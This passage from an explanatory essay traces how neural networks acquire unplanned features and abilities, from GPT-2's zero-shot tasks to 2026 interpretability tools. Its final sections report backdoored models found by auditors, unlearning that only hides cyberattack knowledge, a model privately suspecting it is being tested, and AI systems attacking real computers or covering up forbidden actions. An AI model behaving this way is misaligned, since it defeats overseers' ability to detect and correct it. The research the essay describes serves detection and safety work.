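where the sum runs over the whole text. Some web pages happen to demonstrate a task, for example by quoting a French sentence and then giving the English. For the words of the translation, the terms in this sum are the same ones that a program trained only to translate would minimise. A network that predicted the text perfectly would therefore also have learned whatever those examples can teach about translation. Real networks fall well short of perfect prediction, so the argument does not say which tasks they will learn.

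The team tested GPT-2 on several tasks without changing its weights:

| Task | What the team typed | GPT-2's score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | The passage, the conversation so far and "A:" | 55 | People: 89 |
| French to English | Example pairs, then a new sentence | 11.5 | Best program trained without paired sentences: 33.5 |
| English to French | Example pairs, then a new sentence | 5 | Word-by-word substitution: slightly better |
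| News summaries | The article and "TL;DR:" | 21.4 | Three random sentences from the article: 21.0 |
| Factual questions | Example questions and answers, then a new question | 4.1% | Programs that search documents: 30 to 50% |

The first four scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how much GPT-2's words overlap with those people wrote. Only the first result is impressive. GPT-2 matched or beat three of four older systems that had learned from more than 127,000 examples, although it often used simple tricks, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the passage.

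The translation score is low, but the team was surprised that the network could translate at all, because they had removed non-English pages from its training data. A language detector found only about 10 megabytes of French in the remaining 40 gigabytes, or 0.025 per cent. Most of this was presumably quoted in English pages.

### Searching through prompts instead of units

Before GPT-2, finding unplanned structure usually required access to a network's weights or activations and some skill in analysing them. Anyone who can type a prompt can look for new abilities in a language model, so many more people do. But they can't test every prompt, whereas a researcher could examine all 4,096 units in the sentiment network. GPT-2 divides text into pieces from a vocabulary of 50,257, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of just ten pieces.

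A failed prompt is also weak evidence that an ability is missing. "TL;DR", internet slang for "too long; didn't read", often precedes a summary. When Radford and colleagues left it out of the prompt, GPT-2's summary score fell from 21.4 to 15.0. A tester who did not think of the abbreviation would have underestimated the model. Testers can also miss abilities if they look only at average scores. GPT-2 answered 4.1 per cent of the factual questions correctly overall, but for the 1 per cent of questions on which it was most confident, the figure was 63.1 per cent.

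The smallest version of the model answered no more than 1 per cent of the factual questions correctly, which was no better than giving the most common answer for each type of question. Researchers may therefore learn little from testing a small model about what a larger one trained in the same way can do.

By 2021 researchers were describing this as a general problem. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which testingthewaters quotes, Elhage and colleagues wrote that creators and users routinely discover capabilities they had not known about, some of them harmful, "even years after a large model is trained". They proposed working out the computations inside transformers, partly in the hope of anticipating problems in future models. The passage gives no examples, and its claim about "years" was partly a forecast, because none of the models it names had been public for two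 years.

### The case for foreshadowing

Features and abilities have the same basic cause. The nationality unit in Hinton's family-tree network formed because it helped the network answer many questions, and Radford and colleagues explained GPT's untaught abilities in almost the same way. Anyone who accepted this explanation for the sentiment neuron had reason to expect a larger network trained on more varied text to learn more concepts and skills, and OpenAI did expect this.

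Word vectors are the closest early parallel to prompting. Anyone could download the vectors and query them with analogies, but the gender stereotypes in them went unreported until someone tested for them. Similarly, anyone could get summaries from GPT-2 by typing "TL;DR:".

Experts were also surprised more than once, even when they were looking for something. The researchers who found word-vector offsets, object units in scene networks and the sentiment neuron all used the word "surprising" or something close to it. If people who build and study networks are repeatedly surprised by what training produces, their failure to expect an ability is poor evidence that a model lacks it.

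### The case against

Most of the early finds were unplanned features that helped a network do the task it was trained for, not something new. A unit that detects beds helps a network name bedrooms, and TD-Gammon's new opening plays helped it win at backgammon. GPT-2's summaries are different because people can use them for a purpose its designers never trained it for. Among the findings published before GPT-2, word analogies come closest, but researchers had to do the arithmetic on the word vectors themselves.

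Some of the most striking cases came too late to foreshadow the problem of unexpected abilities, which GPT-3 had already made familiar. Researchers described CLIP's units and AlphaZero's chess concepts in 2021, and the Go programs' trouble with rings of stones in 2022.

The published record also consists mainly of successes, because teams that search a network and find nothing notable seldom write a paper about it. Nobody knows how many searches were done for each famous unit found. Chance alone produces some apparent finds. If a researcher tests 4,096 meaningless units for a link with some concept, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, about 205 will pass.

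*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares interpretability research to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis did not correct for the number of brain regions tested, so it found some that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. Méloux and colleagues point out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal tests can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against specific alternatives.

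The early studies differ in how well they meet this objection. Le and colleagues measured the best face unit before and after training, and OpenAI ran its 2018 tests on an untrained network. Elman made no such comparison for word classes. Unreported failures make it impossible to say *how often* training produces readable structure or useful abilities, but a single well-tested case is enough to show that it can.

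### Comparing the cases

The table separates the three meanings of "unplanned" and adds the time between a network's release and the published finding.

| Finding | Specified in training? | Looked for? | Surprising? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality unit (1986) | No | Useful features in general | No | None |
| Word-vector offsets (2013) | No | Yes, on a hunch | Yes | None |
| Object units in a scene network (2014) | No | Yes | Yes | Short |
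| Gender stereotypes in word vectors (2015–16) | No | Yes | Partly | Two to three years |
| Sentiment unit (2017) | No | Sentiment, but not a single unit | Yes | None |
| Grid-like units (2018) | Partly, through the target | Yes | To some neuroscientists | None |
| GPT-2's translation (2019) | No, and French pages removed | Yes | Yes | None |
| Spider-Man unit in CLIP (2021) | No | No, noticed while browsing | Unclear | 58 days |
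| Chess concepts in AlphaZero (2021) | No | Yes | Unclear | About four years |
| Misjudged rings in Go programs (2022) | No | Some weakness, but not this one | Unclear | About five years from AlphaGo Zero |

Researchers rarely found these structures by accident, and even the surprising ones mostly turned up because someone was looking for something similar. "None" means that the people who trained the network reported the finding together with the network, as one would expect if they already had a question in mind.

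The long delays have more than one cause. The four-year delay for AlphaZero reflects limited access as well as a lack of interest, because outsiders could not inspect its network. Anyone with the word vectors or a copy of a Go program could have looked for the stereotypes or the rings, but both were faults that the standard tests did not cover.

The table also overrepresents short delays, because it omits structures that nobody has found yet. The same bias affects any list of a language model's abilities.

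The early findings gave good reason to expect that training would produce more than designers specified, which is the cause of the capability-discovery problem. They were less of a guide to the problem's extent, because they gave little reason to expect that one model would acquire dozens of separate skills or that ordinary users would find many of them.

### Whether one network predicts the next

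Surprises would matter less if separately trained networks learned the same things, because researchers could study one network and know what to expect from the next. Several early results suggest that networks do learn the same things. NETtalk grouped sounds in much the same way after each retraining, strong sentiment units appeared in several retrained networks, and every CLIP model that Goh and colleagues examined had a unit for Donald Trump.

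The strongest version of this idea is the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, that capable models come to represent the world in much the same way even when their designs and data differ. In *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* (November 2026), tsogt asserts that the hypothesis is right and that weaker models can therefore interpret stronger ones.

The early evidence does not support a claim that strong. Most of the networks that agreed had been trained on the same data with nearly the same design, so networks with different data or designs may not agree. The warning from Méloux and colleagues also applies here, because even two untrained networks tend to respond similarly to similar pictures. A similarity score therefore means little without an untrained pair for comparison.

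When researchers varied the design, the results often changed. Grid-like units depended on the target the modellers chose. Even with the same design, the openings AlphaZero played most often differed between training runs. In the GPT study, Radford and colleagues found that an LSTM's scores on tasks it had not been trained on varied more than a transformer's, although both had learned to predict the same kind of text.

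Shared features would not be enough to determine which abilities a model has, either. GPT-2's average performance improved fairly smoothly with size, so its makers could reasonably have predicted that a larger model would answer more questions correctly, but they would have had no reason from that trend to test it on French.

Predictions from one model to another are probably most reliable when the second is a further-trained version of the first. Shone and Dunlap found that, after such training for a particular purpose, models' new behaviour reused functions that units had learned in the original training. A catalogue of the original model's units could therefore help researchers check later versions.

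### Looking for hidden behaviour in 2026

OpenAI tried to catalogue the units of GPT-2 four years after its release. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), the newer model GPT-4 wrote a description of every unit and scored how well the description predicted the unit's activity. One motive was that a model's outputs may not reveal whether it is deceiving people. The descriptions were imperfect, and very few of the units counted as interpretable.

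By 2026, researchers could use units to find behaviour that someone had deliberately hidden. Shone and Dunlap studied models trained to have concealed faults, such as a backdoor, where a particular trigger switches on different behaviour. They compared each unit with the same unit in the original model to see what the extra training had changed, which helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour.

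They also tested methods of *unlearning*, extra training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. Most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so someone who only asked the model questions might conclude that it was gone.

Another approach translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the model they are studying to turn a list of activations into a short text, and another copy to reconstruct the activations from the text alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. The trained pairs score between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect.

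Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The texts suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. The texts also indicated that the model sometimes suspected it was being tested but didn't write that it did.

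The reconstruction objective doesn't require a text to be true, and some texts are false. For example, the text for a passage about a historical dynasty might mention a king who does not appear in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur at neighbouring positions, and check them in other ways. In one check, they edited a text to change the rhyme the model seemed to be planning from "rabbit" to "mouse", converted the edit back into activations and added it to the running model. The model's rhyme changed about half the time.

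A model's suspicion that it is being tested is harder to verify, because nobody can observe how the model represents its situation. The team could only show that signs of suspicion were more common in tests than in real use, and became rarer when the tests were more realistic.

These tools have changed the field's goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's team announced a move from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving practical safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, where the team said on 3 December 2026 that it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

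One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch fewer faults. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. Another reason is that Claude and other systems have already misbehaved, in some cases by attacking real computer systems or trying to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

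Anthropic already runs monitors that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. testingthewaters proposes judging any such explanation by whether it predicts a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.
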